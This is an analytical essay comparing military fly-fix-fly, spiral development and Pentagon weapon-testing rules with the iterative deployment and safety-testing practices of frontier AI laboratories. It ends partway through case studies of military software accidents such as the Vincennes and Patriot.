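# Fielding as testing: military software and the iterative deployment of frontier AI

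## Fly-fix-fly, spiral development and iterative deployment

Fielding a system means giving it to the people who will use it for real work or combat. Armed forces and artificial intelligence (AI) companies both field systems before they finish testing them, and both rely on use to reveal the remaining faults. This practice has three names. In *fly-fix-fly*, the oldest, engineers operate a system until something fails, fix the fault and operate it again. *Spiral development* comes from software engineering, and the US military adopted it in the early 2000s. Developers build a system in repeated rounds, analyzing the remaining risks to decide what to do in each round and whether to start the next. In *iterative deployment*, AI laboratories release successive models to real users to learn from their use before releasing stronger ones.

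All three replace some testing with use. Military programmes divide testing into two kinds. Developmental testing, run by or for the developer, shows whether a system meets its specification, such as whether a radar has the range that the contract demands. Operational testing takes place in realistic conditions with typical users and shows whether the system works for its mission, such as whether an ordinary crew can find the target with that radar in bad weather. A system can pass the developmental tests and fail the operational ones, because a specification is a guess about what users will need. At the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which since September 2025 also calls itself the Department of War), a Director, Operational Test and Evaluation reports on the operational tests to the Secretary and to Congress. A gate is a decision point at which evidence must meet a stated standard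 before a system goes further. Concurrency means producing or fielding a system while it is still being developed and tested.

### Fly-fix-fly

Before the 1940s, designers dealt with the obvious hazards in the first design and corrected the rest as they turned up in testing or in service. *The History of System Safety* calls the aviation version of this method fly-fix-fly. Engineers designed an aircraft with the best knowledge they had, pilots flew it until a problem appeared or it crashed, and the engineers corrected the problem and sent the aircraft up again. The method worked best with aircraft that flew low and slow, according to the same source.

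Fly-fix-fly probably suited slow, cheap aircraft for three reasons. A slow machine that breaks near the ground often leaves a pilot who can describe what happened and a wreck that investigators can examine. It is also cheap enough that builders can afford to lose some while learning from the failures. And its faults are largely separable, so a mechanic can strengthen a cracked strut without affecting the engine. Each correction therefore lasts, and the list of faults gets shorter.

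Accidents became more expensive as aircraft became faster and pricier. According to the Air Force Safety Agency's *Air Force System Safety Handbook* (2000), the US Air Force had more than 10 aircraft mishaps per 100,000 flight hours in the mid-1950s and lost about $100 million a year. By the late 1980s the rate had fallen below 2, but annual losses were approaching $1 billion. Inflation must account for part of the increase, and the price of modern aircraft for much of the rest. Late repairs were also expensive. The agency conservatively estimated that 66 safety changes to the F-14 fighter between 1973 and 1982 cost at least $110 million.

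Engineers had objected to the method well before then. William Stieglitz told a meeting of aeronautical engineers in September 1946 that manufacturers must design safety into an airplane, just as they do performance and structural integrity. Nuclear weapons and space flight made the objection hard to resist because these systems had to be safe the first time, as losses of Atlas F missiles later showed. In 1962 the Air Force issued a safety specification for its ballistic missiles, and in 1969 a military standard, MIL-STD-882, extended the approach to all the services. The Air Force Safety Agency summarizes the approach that replaced fly-fix-fly as "identify-analyze-control".

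In one of the agency's cases, a safety engineer on the PAVE LOW helicopter found that a loss of voltage in a radar circuit would command the aircraft to fly at zero altitude, with no warning to the pilot. He knew that two other aircraft types carried the same system, so he checked with their programme staff. All three types stopped flying certain low-level missions until engineers had corrected the fault. Under fly-fix-fly, engineers would have found the fault only after a crash, and perhaps after several, because such a crash looks at first like pilot error.

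The statistical evidence that the newer approach works is weaker than such cases suggest. The F-14, whose airframe had a formal safety programme, had 5.77 accidents from material failure per 100,000 hours, compared with 9.52 for the older F-4, which had no such programme. But the agency itself warns that the two aircraft also differed in technology, contractors and operating environment.

### Boehm's spiral and its look-alikes

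*A Spiral Model of Software Development and Enhancement* (Boehm, 1988) calls the software version of fly-fix-fly "code-and-fix", which means writing some code and then fixing the problems in it. The first complaint of Barry Boehm, who worked at the defence contractor TRW, was that after a number of fixes the code became so poorly structured that every further fix was very expensive. In other words, faults in a large program can't be fixed separately from the rest of it, as a cracked strut can.

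The standard remedy was the waterfall model, in which a project moves through fixed stages and completes the documents for each before starting the next. Boehm thought this right for compilers and secure operating systems. For interactive software, it had led projects to write detailed specifications for things they poorly understood, followed by large quantities of unusable code. A third approach, evolutionary development, gave users a working product early and then used operational experience to decide how to extend it. It suited people who knew what they wanted only when they saw it, but Boehm found it generally hard to distinguish from code-and-fix.

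In his own model, the choice among these approaches depends on risk. Each round starts from the objectives for the part of the product being developed, the alternative ways of building it, and constraints such as cost and schedule. The team compares the alternatives against the objectives and constraints, which usually reveals the uncertainties that threaten the project. It then looks for a cost-effective way to resolve them, such as a prototype, simulation, benchmark or user questionnaire. The next step depends on the remaining risk. If doubts about performance or the user interface dominate, the team builds a more detailed prototype. If it has settled those and the main risk is now in writing the program and fitting its parts together, it moves on to specification and coding in the waterfall manner. Each round ends with a review, in which the main people and organisations concerned go over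 everything the round has produced, including the plan and resources for the next one, and commit to continuing.

A round of the spiral need not involve any code. When TRW applied the model to its own programming tools, "Round 0" occupied five part-time staff for two to three months. They feared that the company would spend heavily for little gain, or would buy improvements that did not fit its way of working. After interviews, a cost model and a study of earlier projects, they expected productivity to double in five years. They also ruled out a single shared computer, because TRW's projects had different levels of security classification. The company used these findings to justify paying for the next phase, a six-person task force for six months. Boehm treated a whole project as a test of the hypothesis that software could improve some operational mission, and the spiral ends whenever that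 hypothesis fails.

Twelve years later many projects claimed to follow the model, and Boehm (2000), in *Spiral Development*, set out six "invariants" by which to recognise the real thing:

1. The team works out the operating concept, requirements, plans, design and key code together, since a choice in one can make another unachievable.
2. Every round covers objectives, constraints, alternatives, risks, a review by the parties with a stake in the system, and a commitment to proceed.
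3. Risk determines how much effort goes into each activity, testing included.
4. Risk determines how much detail each document or component needs.
5. Three milestones mark growing commitments by those parties: to work on an architecture, to support the system for its whole life, and to support its operation.
6. Attention goes to the whole system and its life cycle, and not only to writing the software.

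A project must meet the conditions of each milestone before it can proceed. For the second, it must have resolved its major risks or covered them with a management plan, and the parties can hold it up if it has not. The third, initial operational capability, is when the system is fielded. It requires readiness tests and the preparation of software, sites and users.

Boehm illustrates the third invariant with the question of how long to test before shipping. He measures risk exposure as the probability of a loss multiplied by its size, and adds two exposures that depend on the testing time *t*:

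RE(*t*) = P_defect(*t*) × S_defect(*t*) + P_delay(*t*) × S_delay(*t*)

More testing lowers the expected loss from defects but raises the expected loss from competitors reaching the market first. The total is lowest after a little testing for an internet start-up and after much more for a nuclear power plant. Both losses are measured in the producer's profit, so harm to outsiders counts only to the extent that the producer loses business because of it, although Boehm's own checklist of parties to consider includes the general public.

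He also listed seven "hazardous spiral look-alikes", processes that go round in cycles and break at least one invariant.

| Look-alike | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| A string of small waterfall projects, despite serious doubts about technology, bought-in components or the user interface | The team commits itself to requirements before it knows that they are achievable |
| Phases that exclude key parties, such as users or maintainers | Critical risks escape notice |
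| Evolutionary or incremental development that ignores risk | The first release works, but later ones need a different design |
| An impeccable spiral plan with no commitment to managing the risks | The team writes the risks down and carries on |
| Complete specifications where decisions could wait | Early choices lock in an awkward product |
| Evolutionary development with no architecture for the system's whole life | Later needs, such as safety and security, do not fit |
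| Purely logical design methods | Cost and performance go unexamined |

Boehm argues that a team that throws together a prototype and plans to evolve it until users are satisfied is relying on unexamined assumptions. The first release must be good enough to keep users engaged, its architecture must be able to grow, and the organisations that use it must be able to change as fast as it does. Iteration alone does not make these assumptions true. Boehm did not object to learning from users, though. TRW once designed an information system to meet a contract requirement for one-second responses, at an estimated cost of nearly $100 million. Before fielding anything, TRW learned from users of a prototype that four seconds would satisfy them 90 percent of the time, and the cost fell to $30 million.

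### The Pentagon's spiral

The Pentagon wrote "spiral development" into its rules while people were still arguing over its meaning. The February 2000 workshop that led to Boehm's report found that the term needed a clear and widely understood definition. Pete Aldridge, the department's top acquisition official, later sent the services a memorandum defining it because "there has been some confusion" about the term, Inside Defense reported. The Department of Defense's *Operation of the Defense Acquisition System* (2003), Instruction 5000.2 of 12 May 2003, made "evolutionary acquisition" the preferred strategy for buying mature technology quickly and named spiral development as one way to do this. The aim was to deliver capability to users quickly and in increments, with users, testers and developers working together.

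In acquisition usage, spiral development began without a fixed end state, whereas incremental development deferred later releases that planners had already defined. For Boehm, the distinguishing feature of a spiral was risk analysis. A programme can have both features, but one with an open end state and no risk analysis is one of his spiral look-alikes.

Officials were still trying to clarify the term "spiral" in working sessions in 2005, according to the *Guide for Using the Incremental Commitment Model (ICM) for Systems Engineering* (2008), and the model that grew out of those sessions was meant partly to avoid common misreadings of it. In December 2008 the Department of Defense replaced its 2003 instruction with *DoDI 5000.02* (2008), which kept evolutionary acquisition. The Defense Acquisition University, which trains the department's buyers, explained the new rule in terms of increments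 that start when their technology is mature enough. The 2003 instruction had endorsed "spiral", but the term appears to have dropped out of official use at about this point.

### OpenAI's iterative deployment

OpenAI traces its doctrine of iterative deployment to GPT-2, a model it at first declined to release. GPT-2 was a language model, a program trained to predict the next word of a text, with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019), OpenAI announced that it would withhold the full model and publish a much smaller one, because it feared people would use the full version for misleading news, impersonation, spam and phishing. It called the decision an experiment and was unsure that it was right. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work, but said the delay would limit how many did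 so at first and leave time for discussion.

In May 2019 OpenAI released a version of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters, gave the two larger versions to partners in AI and security research, and called this staged release. The purpose was to let people assess the models and the effects of each stage before the next. OpenAI weighed how easily people could produce coherent text with each size, how soon others would replicate it, what use it had observed, and how much demand there was for beneficial uses. By the time of its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, OpenAI had released the version with 774 million parameters, and outside groups were studying misuse by extremists, bias, and whether statistical methods could detect the model's output. OpenAI released the full model months later.

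This procedure meets Boehm's invariants fairly well. The company named a risk, gathered evidence about it between rounds, and decided on each release separately. But it published no standard that the evidence had to meet, and it did not need agreement from anyone outside.

From 2020 OpenAI offered newer models through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to a model that stays on the company's computers. OpenAI could therefore observe use and cut off access, which it could not do once people had downloaded a model. In 2023, after holding GPT-4 back for more than six months to study it, the company argued that no amount of laboratory work can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a system. It concluded that learning from real use was a critical part of making AI safer, though some systems might need a longer wait than GPT-4 had.

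OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gave the doctrine a theory in early 2025. The company wrote that it had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across cognitive tasks, to arrive in a sudden jump, but now expected a series of steadily more useful systems. If progress is continuous, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, whereas before a sudden jump, today's models offer little more than practice for the decisive one. From the premise that progress is continuous, which others dispute, OpenAI drew three aims for iterative deployment: to understand safety and misuse better, give society time to adapt, and put the benefits of AI into people's hands.

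The third aim has no counterpart in a test programme. It is a reason to release a model whether or not the release teaches anything, so a company that holds it will have some case for releasing a model almost regardless of the evidence. The post does include limits: OpenAI foresaw models whose risks would be unacceptable relative to their benefits, and said it might confine those to controlled settings or trusted users. It also granted that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. This is a considerable concession, because the post's approach depends on learning from one system how to make the next one safe.

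The post gave GPT-2 as an example of the abandoned view, calling the caution around it "outsized". *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (thezvi) quotes what was presumably an earlier wording, "disproportionate". *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports the objections of Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research. He called the 2019 release fully consistent with iterative deployment, because OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one. He wrote that none of the caution had rested on the idea that AGI would arrive in a jump. He worried more about the burden of proof, because the new account seemed to him to treat concerns as alarmist until there was overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and to recommend shipping in the meantime.

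The 2019 documents mostly support Brundage, though as first-named author of the May update he is not a neutral witness. The reasons OpenAI gave at the time concern deceptive and abusive text, not a jump to AGI. The company's reading also has some support, since the February post presented the decision as a trial of publication norms for a field whose dangers might grow. But a danger that grows over time is closer to the continuous picture than to the discontinuous one.

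OpenAI's chief executive has since moved partly towards Brundage's view. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) still calls the worry about GPT-2 misplaced in retrospect, but credits it with leading the company to iterative deployment, which he does not regard as its only safety strategy. The outcome cannot show that the worry was misplaced. Little visible harm followed a release that OpenAI had deliberately slowed, which could mean either that the model was harmless or that the precaution worked. Stieglitz had met the same difficulty in aviation, where nobody can prove which design feature prevented an accident that did not happen.

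Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them minor, but that some of OpenAI's systems may differ a great deal from their predecessors. Small changes between models, like the low speeds of early aircraft, keep each failure similar to the one before, so what engineers learned from the previous one still applies.

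### The loop in five steps

The three practices follow the same loop: check, expose, notice, fix, and bear the harm. In the check, somebody examines the system before first use and decides that it is fit to try. For early aircraft, this decision relied on the designer's best knowledge. Boehm asked for prototypes, readiness tests and the agreement of everyone with a stake. OpenAI describes evaluations during training, outside testers who try to provoke harmful behaviour, and criteria for deployment.

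The next step is exposure. Wider exposure gives developers more to learn from, but also allows more to go wrong. A test with one pilot in one aircraft puts little at risk and yields information slowly. When a model is open to the public, people use it in ways no tester would have thought of, and all of those uses may appear in the same week.

Someone also has to notice the failure. A crash is hard to miss, but a phishing message written with GPT-2 looks like any other. The evidence OpenAI listed in May 2019 included experts' inferences about "unobservable uses", which amounts to admitting that it could not see some of the ways people used the model.

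The fix has to remove the fault without causing a regression, a new fault in something that worked before. Code-and-fix failed because its fixes caused regressions. The developer can instead do a rollback, withdrawing the new version and restoring the old one. A company can do that with a model on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies that people have downloaded.

Someone bears the harm that a failure causes before it is fixed. A test pilot knew that the aircraft was unproven and had agreed to fly it, but a person who receives a phishing message written with an AI system neither makes nor uses that system and has not agreed to the risk.

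## What is checked before first use

Under the strictest American rule on testing weapons before buying them in bulk, a major weapon programme may not go beyond low-rate initial production (its first small lots) until it has completed operational testing. Congress passed the rule, now section 4171 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, in 1989. The National Academies recount that Congress began to require reports on operational tests in 1971 and created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E, or the test office) in 1983.

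### Full-rate production

Before the tests begin, the director approves the plan and its budget in writing and decides how many units the programme must buy for testing. The contractor's employees may help only in roles the Pentagon plans to give them when the system is used in combat, such as maintenance. Simulations and document reviews alone don't count as operational tests. After the tests, the director reports whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the system is effective and suitable for combat. The Secretary and Congress's defence committees receive identical reports, and the Pentagon may not make its final decision on full-rate production until the committees have theirs.

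Section 4171 requires a weapon to be tested but does not require it to pass. The Pentagon can still order hundreds of a system that the director has reported as unsuitable for combat. A neighbouring section of the U.S. Code mentions the "successful completion" of operational testing, but only in describing what the early lots are for. The requirement still has some force, because the committees that vote on funding must receive the director's findings before an official can approve a failing weapon.

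The law also leaves the Pentagon several ways to field a weapon before the director reports. One is through the early production lots, which supply units for the tests but also establish a production line and let output rise in an orderly way. Congress therefore accepted from the start that some production would overlap with testing. For warships and military satellites, the early lots are the minimum needed to preserve the production base, which could be a large part of the fleet for a small class of ships. The Pentagon may also put a system into operational use, or release money to buy it, before the final decision. Since 2006, the law has required the director to report the test results to Congress as soon as practicable afterwards.

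The military has a separate route for urgent needs. *Selecting and Transitioning Pathways*, a guide from the Defense Acquisition University, gives the goal as planning in a few weeks and development and production in months. Reviews are "aggressively streamlined", and a single solution may cost up to $525 million to develop or $3.065 billion to buy, in 2020 dollars. Troops under attack from a new kind of drone may reasonably accept a jammer that works half the time if the alternative is nothing. But if the jammer stays in service after the emergency ends, it is no better tested than it was before.

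### Software that reaches users first

In October 2020 the Department of Defense issued *Operation of the Software Acquisition Pathway*, a set of rules for custom software written on the assumption that users will receive an unfinished product. The rules follow a 2019 law under which a software programme on this pathway does not count as a major programme, whatever its cost, so the production rule in section 4171 does not normally apply to it.

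A team on the pathway starts with a *minimum viable product*, an early version that users try and comment on. If that version is good enough for operational use, it becomes the *minimum viable capability release*, the first set of features fit for an operational environment. If not, the team works towards that release. For ordinary applications, the team must complete "appropriate operational test" and deploy the release within a year of first committing money to the software, then deliver new capabilities at least annually. For example, a team writing a mission planner for helicopter crews might give one squadron a version that only draws routes, learn that the crews mostly want weather data, and add it before the first release.

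The official responsible for the programme approves its test strategy, and the test office has the final word only if the programme is on that office's oversight list. Fielding then depends partly on the users, since the rules define "operational acceptance" as the point when one or more units, informed by the tests, decide to use the software in military operations. Conditions are tighter for software inside an aircraft or vehicle. Until the military has accepted the aircraft or vehicle, new versions go to a realistic test environment, and the test strategy must include a safety risk assessment.

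A one-year deadline is compatible with Boehm's risk-driven rounds because it fixes only the date. If tests show that the weather data is unreliable, the team can still base the release on the evidence by leaving that data out and shipping the routes on time. The team doesn't have this option when it can't remove the unready part, as with a tool that only recommends targets. Somebody then has to miss the deadline or lower the standard, which each programme sets for itself in its test strategy.

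More programmes will face that choice. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the pathway the preferred one for all software development in business and weapon systems, according to the Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*.

### Fewer testers and new kinds of evidence

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth cut the test office to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. The office had 94 staff before the cut, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). His memorandum, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), also ended the office's contractor support and put its senior civilian leaders on leave. He expected to save more than $300 million a year by removing work he called redundant and non-statutory, which in his view slowed the delivery of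 weapons.

Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined the effects a year later in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The authorised civilian posts it lists add up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026, so by then the Pentagon had restored about a quarter of the posts it had cut. The oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025, for several reasons.

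The officers who assess individual programmes told GAO that they now had more programmes each, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They thought this increased the risk that weapons would reach troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". They also worried that the services could use another fast route, the *middle tier* pathway for prototypes and rapid fielding, to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. These officers have an interest in the size of their own office, and they were predicting a risk rather than counting missed faults. But such shortfalls are hard to count, because many of the people who would have documented them have left.

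The Acquisition Transformation Strategy of November 2025 made the cut part of a wider policy. Under the heading "Reduce Test Oversight", the Department of War hands oversight of testing back to the services for most programmes. This is less drastic than letting developers evaluate their own systems, because since the 1970s the services have had test agencies that are independent of a system's developers and report to the service's chief. But a chief who wants a weapon is not neutral about its test results, and the test office, unlike the services' agencies, does not report to the chiefs.

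The strategy also promises more testers and better test ranges. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025) concluded that the Pentagon needed to update its testing policies to support modernization. In the U.S. Army's *Department of War Overhauls Acquisition to Speed New Technology to Troops*, Army analysts insist that the new mandate "does not call for cutting corners".

The strategy's incentives are harder to defend. The department wants to reward programme managers who take risks "that result in successful outcomes". A manager who skips a necessary test and gets lucky looks the same as one who correctly judged the test unnecessary, so the policy will reward both. The Pentagon has even begun to use faster buying methods for nuclear systems, including a sea-launched cruise missile, according to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon, Congress Push Military Acquisition Changes*.

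The test office, DOT&E, is changing what it uses as evidence. Carroll Quade, whom Hegseth appointed to run it, sets out the plan in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026). The office will try to base its assessments on data from a system's whole life, including contractors' own tests and the "operational employment of Minimum Viable Products".

Under section 4171, testing normally comes before the production decision, which comes before wide use. When the evidence comes from a minimum viable product, use comes first, and part of the evaluation is studying what happened to the first users. This has advantages, since crews will use the software in unscripted ways, and perhaps for far more hours than a test budget allows.

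Testers choose conditions to find a system's limits, while a unit uses the software for whatever it has to do that month. If nobody jams the network, the data from that use won't show how the software performs under jamming. Testers also know the right answers because they placed the targets themselves, whereas a squadron may never learn that the software missed a target.

Quade's plan addresses some of this. He keeps designed experiments and statistical analysis among the office's priorities, and wants diagnostics built into software so that faults show up early. He also foresees measures to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing. The separation adds time and duplicates work, but it also helps operational testers catch a bad specification, because they had no part in writing it.

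### Commercial models within 30 days

The Pentagon has set a much shorter deadline for frontier models. In an AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, Hegseth told the Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with vendors to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models (Department of War, 2026). By comparison, Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available in its cloud for top-secret work, as Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) notes.

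The new models could reach many users. A month earlier the Pentagon had launched GenAI.mil, a platform for its three million personnel, according to GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes plans to run commercial models such as Grok on both classified and unclassified networks. The strategy also extends beyond office work, with one project developing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, for uses "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it.

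Hegseth named "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas in which officials must eliminate "blockers", and set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not found in statute. The board can't waive section 4171, which is statute, but that section covers major weapon programmes, not chatbot subscriptions. Most of the testing rules for a commercial model are therefore probably departmental policy, which the board can waive.

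Hegseth's justification was that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means roughly how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. Boehm's formula compares much the same two risks, but the right balance differs between systems, so someone has to work it out for each one. The memorandum fixes the balance in advance for everything from drafting assistants to strike planning.

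The department's measurements reflect the same preference. Project leaders report monthly on how fast they deploy, and later funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects the mission. Hegseth did order one new test of the models themselves, a benchmark for "model objectivity" due within 90 days. It accompanies his ban on models whose "ideological" tuning interferes with truthful answers, and has little to do with whether a model is reliable enough for battle management.

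A 30-day limit still allows testing. A prepared team could run automated tests on a new model within a week and restrict it to low-risk work until slower tests finished. But the 30 days begin when the vendor releases the model, even if no one in the Pentagon understands it yet, so in practice the department will have to rely heavily on the vendor's checks.

### The laboratories' thresholds

OpenAI's release rules are in its Preparedness Framework, which it rewrote in April 2025. The company tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model counts as "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and as "Critical" if it could open up new ones. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High model needs safeguards that sufficiently minimize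 the risk before release, and a Critical one needs them during development as well. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leadership, which decides.

These thresholds are closer to true gates than section 4171 is, because they specify in advance a finding that changes what the company must do. Usually, though, the company still releases the model, but on different terms. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its model Claude Opus 4 had reached the company's threshold for help with biological and chemical weapons, so it released the model with tighter security and stronger filters. That is a reasonable response to uncertain evidence if the safeguards work, which the company again judged for itself.

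Competitors can also affect the standard. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic went further in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, by dropping its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It now relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

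There is a serious argument for such clauses, because a careful company that stops alone takes its own model off the market while the danger from other models remains. But the clauses make the decision about whether a particular model is safe enough depend partly on rivals' behaviour, and they are most likely to apply when competition is closest. A safety test has little influence on the release schedule if the company already knows it will follow its competitors.

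Outsiders see part of this process. When a laboratory releases a model, it usually publishes a system card (Google calls it a model card) describing the tests and their results. Groups such as METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI systems work on their own, and the UK's AI Security Institute test some models before release. The laboratory invites them, decides how much access they get and for how long, and gives them no vote on the release.

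### Days instead of months

In April 2025 Cristina Criddle reported in the *Financial Times* that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Some testers had less than a week before the planned release of o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering. People familiar with the work told her that testers had six months for GPT-4. One person who tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Former employees also complained that OpenAI ran some tests on earlier versions of its models rather than the versions it released.

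OpenAI replied that automation and other efficiencies had made its evaluations faster, and that the versions it tested were basically identical to the released ones. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, thought the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automated tests can cover more in a day than people used to cover in weeks, but they mostly look for problems that somebody has already thought of, so they may miss a danger that people would find only after two months of probing. Most of Criddle's sources were anonymous, so the dispute is hard to settle from outside. METR made a similar complaint under its own name, writing that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time and with simple tools, and that more effort might well have drawn out stronger performance.

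Google's case was more about publication than testing. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, as "experimental", and within days opened it to all users of its Gemini app. The model card followed about three weeks later. Tulsee Doshi, who led product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that an experimental release was a limited way to get feedback on a model and improve it before the production launch. She said Google had already done safety tests and adversarial red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour.

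The Pentagon's minimum viable product rests on the same idea, but it typically goes to chosen users who know that they are evaluating it. Anyone with a Google account could use Gemini 2.5 Pro, including for real work. The model was labeled as unfinished, but outsiders didn't have the document they needed to judge how unfinished it was. In 2023, Google and other companies had promised the White House that they would publish reports on significant new public releases.

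### Who can stop a release

The people with the power to delay a release differ a good deal between these systems.

| Release | Who decides | Who else can hold it up |
|---|---|---|
| Full-rate production of a major weapon | Pentagon leadership | The test office, until it has approved the test plan and delivered its report |
| Software on the 2020 pathway | An acquisition official, and the unit that will use it | The test office, if the programme is on its oversight list |
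| A commercial model inside the Pentagon | The Chief Digital and AI Office, working with the Chief Information Officer | Officials who enforce other requirements, unless the board waives them |
| An OpenAI model | Company leadership | The company's board, which can reverse the decision |

Boehm wanted a system's main stakeholders to agree before a project continued. The first row of the table is the only one where someone who neither builds the system nor wants to use it is guaranteed a role, and that role is only to report. The test office can make the Pentagon wait for evidence, but the Pentagon still decides whether to act on it.

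Recent law gives the public a weaker version of this for frontier models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and, by the day they deploy a new frontier model, a transparency report summarizing their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. Like section 4171, the law requires a report but no particular result, though here the developer writes the report itself. The law also doesn't count access given primarily to develop or evaluate a model as deployment, which leaves some room to argue that a public release labelled experimental is exempt.

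The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including with adversarial testing, and to reduce any "systemic" risks they find. Developers don't need a regulator's approval before release. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

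## What use reveals that tests miss

The strongest argument for learning in the field is that real use exposes a system to conditions testers did not think to create. A drone in service encounters combinations of weather, terrain and radio noise that no test range offers. Tired or hurried people operate it, and they find shortcuts its designers never intended. In war, an enemy also studies the drone and changes his methods to defeat it, so a test result can be out of date within months. Similarly, some customers of AI models want to get around the safeguards.

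But testers can bring many of these conditions to a trial. They can put jammers on a range and use tired sailors instead of the contractor's engineers. So when a fault turns up in service, it matters whether testers could have found it first in a realistic trial, with less at stake.

### Ding's four cases

Scholars usually explain accidents with complex military technology in one of two ways. According to normal accidents theory, accidents are unavoidable in systems that are very complex and tightly coupled, where a small mishap spreads before anyone can stop it. High reliability theory holds that some organisations run such systems safely because they learn from failures and defer to experienced operators. In *Machine Failing* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding objects that both theories concentrate on what happens once a system is in service. He instead studies how the military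 bought and developed the software, often decades earlier.

American military software has typically followed the waterfall model, so operators first comment on it during the final tests. Ding thinks this causes accidents in three ways. Designers produce confusing displays and controls, they don't learn how crews will really use the system, and by the time operators point out a hazard, the design is too expensive to change. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps that put 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant decisions at the concept stage, long before most operators see the system. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, told him about an early interface for the Patriot air defence system that was so sensitive that an insect could have changed the settings by landing on it. Hawley had found this in user tests, but the Army had already spent the money, so it fielded the interface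 anyway.

Ding tests his theory on three accidents that other scholars usually attribute to complexity or poor training. This is sensible because a new theory gains more support from cases that rival theories seemed to explain. In each case, he looks for evidence that only his theory predicts, such as a known fault that more training could not have fixed. He includes a fourth case, a success, because the Air Force developed that software differently. All four cases are American, partly because he needed access to interviews and archives.

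But every accident among Ding's cases comes from a waterfall project, and the only success comes from an iterative one. When nearly all military software comes from waterfall projects, nearly all accidents will too. His cases can therefore show how late feedback contributes to an accident, but not how much more often it does so than early feedback.

In July 1988 the USS Vincennes, a warship with the highly automated Aegis combat system, shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Aegis had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacker would. The display did not show how fast altitude was changing, so operators had to work it out themselves during combat by comparing readings taken at different times. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with forerunners of Aegis, had pressed for such an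 indicator in the 1970s. His managers had some reasonable objections, including limited screen space and the risk of overloading the crew. They also said the Navy had never asked for the indicator. Jaffe complained that the Navy officers who advised RCA had no experience of operating these systems and reviewed the specification in a single meeting of a few hours.

The crew's mistake has another possible explanation. Aegis may have given the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one to a Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. When the crew asked about the old number, they would have received the Navy aircraft's altitude.

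A realistic trial could probably have exposed either fault, but the Navy's trials were not realistic. Congress's auditors finished their interviews before the shootdown and published their report three weeks after it. They found that the contractor's test site was on land and could not fire missiles. On the test ranges, threats came only from a predictable area, and crews could often tell when one was coming. Crews with that much warning had little need to work out whether an ambiguous aircraft was climbing.

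The Patriot case gives even less support to early fielding, because more use would only have confirmed what tests had already shown. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, three of the system's 12 engagements involved friendly aircraft. Patriot missiles killed two British airmen and an American pilot, and in the third incident an F-16 pilot destroyed a Patriot radar that had locked on to him. The Army already knew about much of the problem. Training exercises had shown that the system was poor at telling friend from foe, and operational testers had found that it could mistake an aircraft for a radar-seeking missile. Nobody corrected that fault or told the crews about it in training.

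Of the faults in Ding's cases, one in the Patriot radars comes closest to something only use would reveal. When the radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could combine to produce a false missile track. Ding regards this as relatively unpredictable. A trial with several batteries side by side might have revealed it, but someone would first have had to suspect that the spacing mattered, and then find the extra batteries.

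The USS John S. McCain is the case where workarounds mattered most. The destroyer hit an oil tanker near Singapore in August 2017, and ten sailors died. Crews had regularly disabled the ship's steering touch screen because they were afraid of moving the rudder by accident, and they ignored fault warnings on a crowded display. The captain had found some automated functions hard to understand during sea trials, so he got used to running the system in backup mode, partly on the advice of two other captains. Backup mode removed built-in safeguards and let crew in different parts of the ship take control of the steering.

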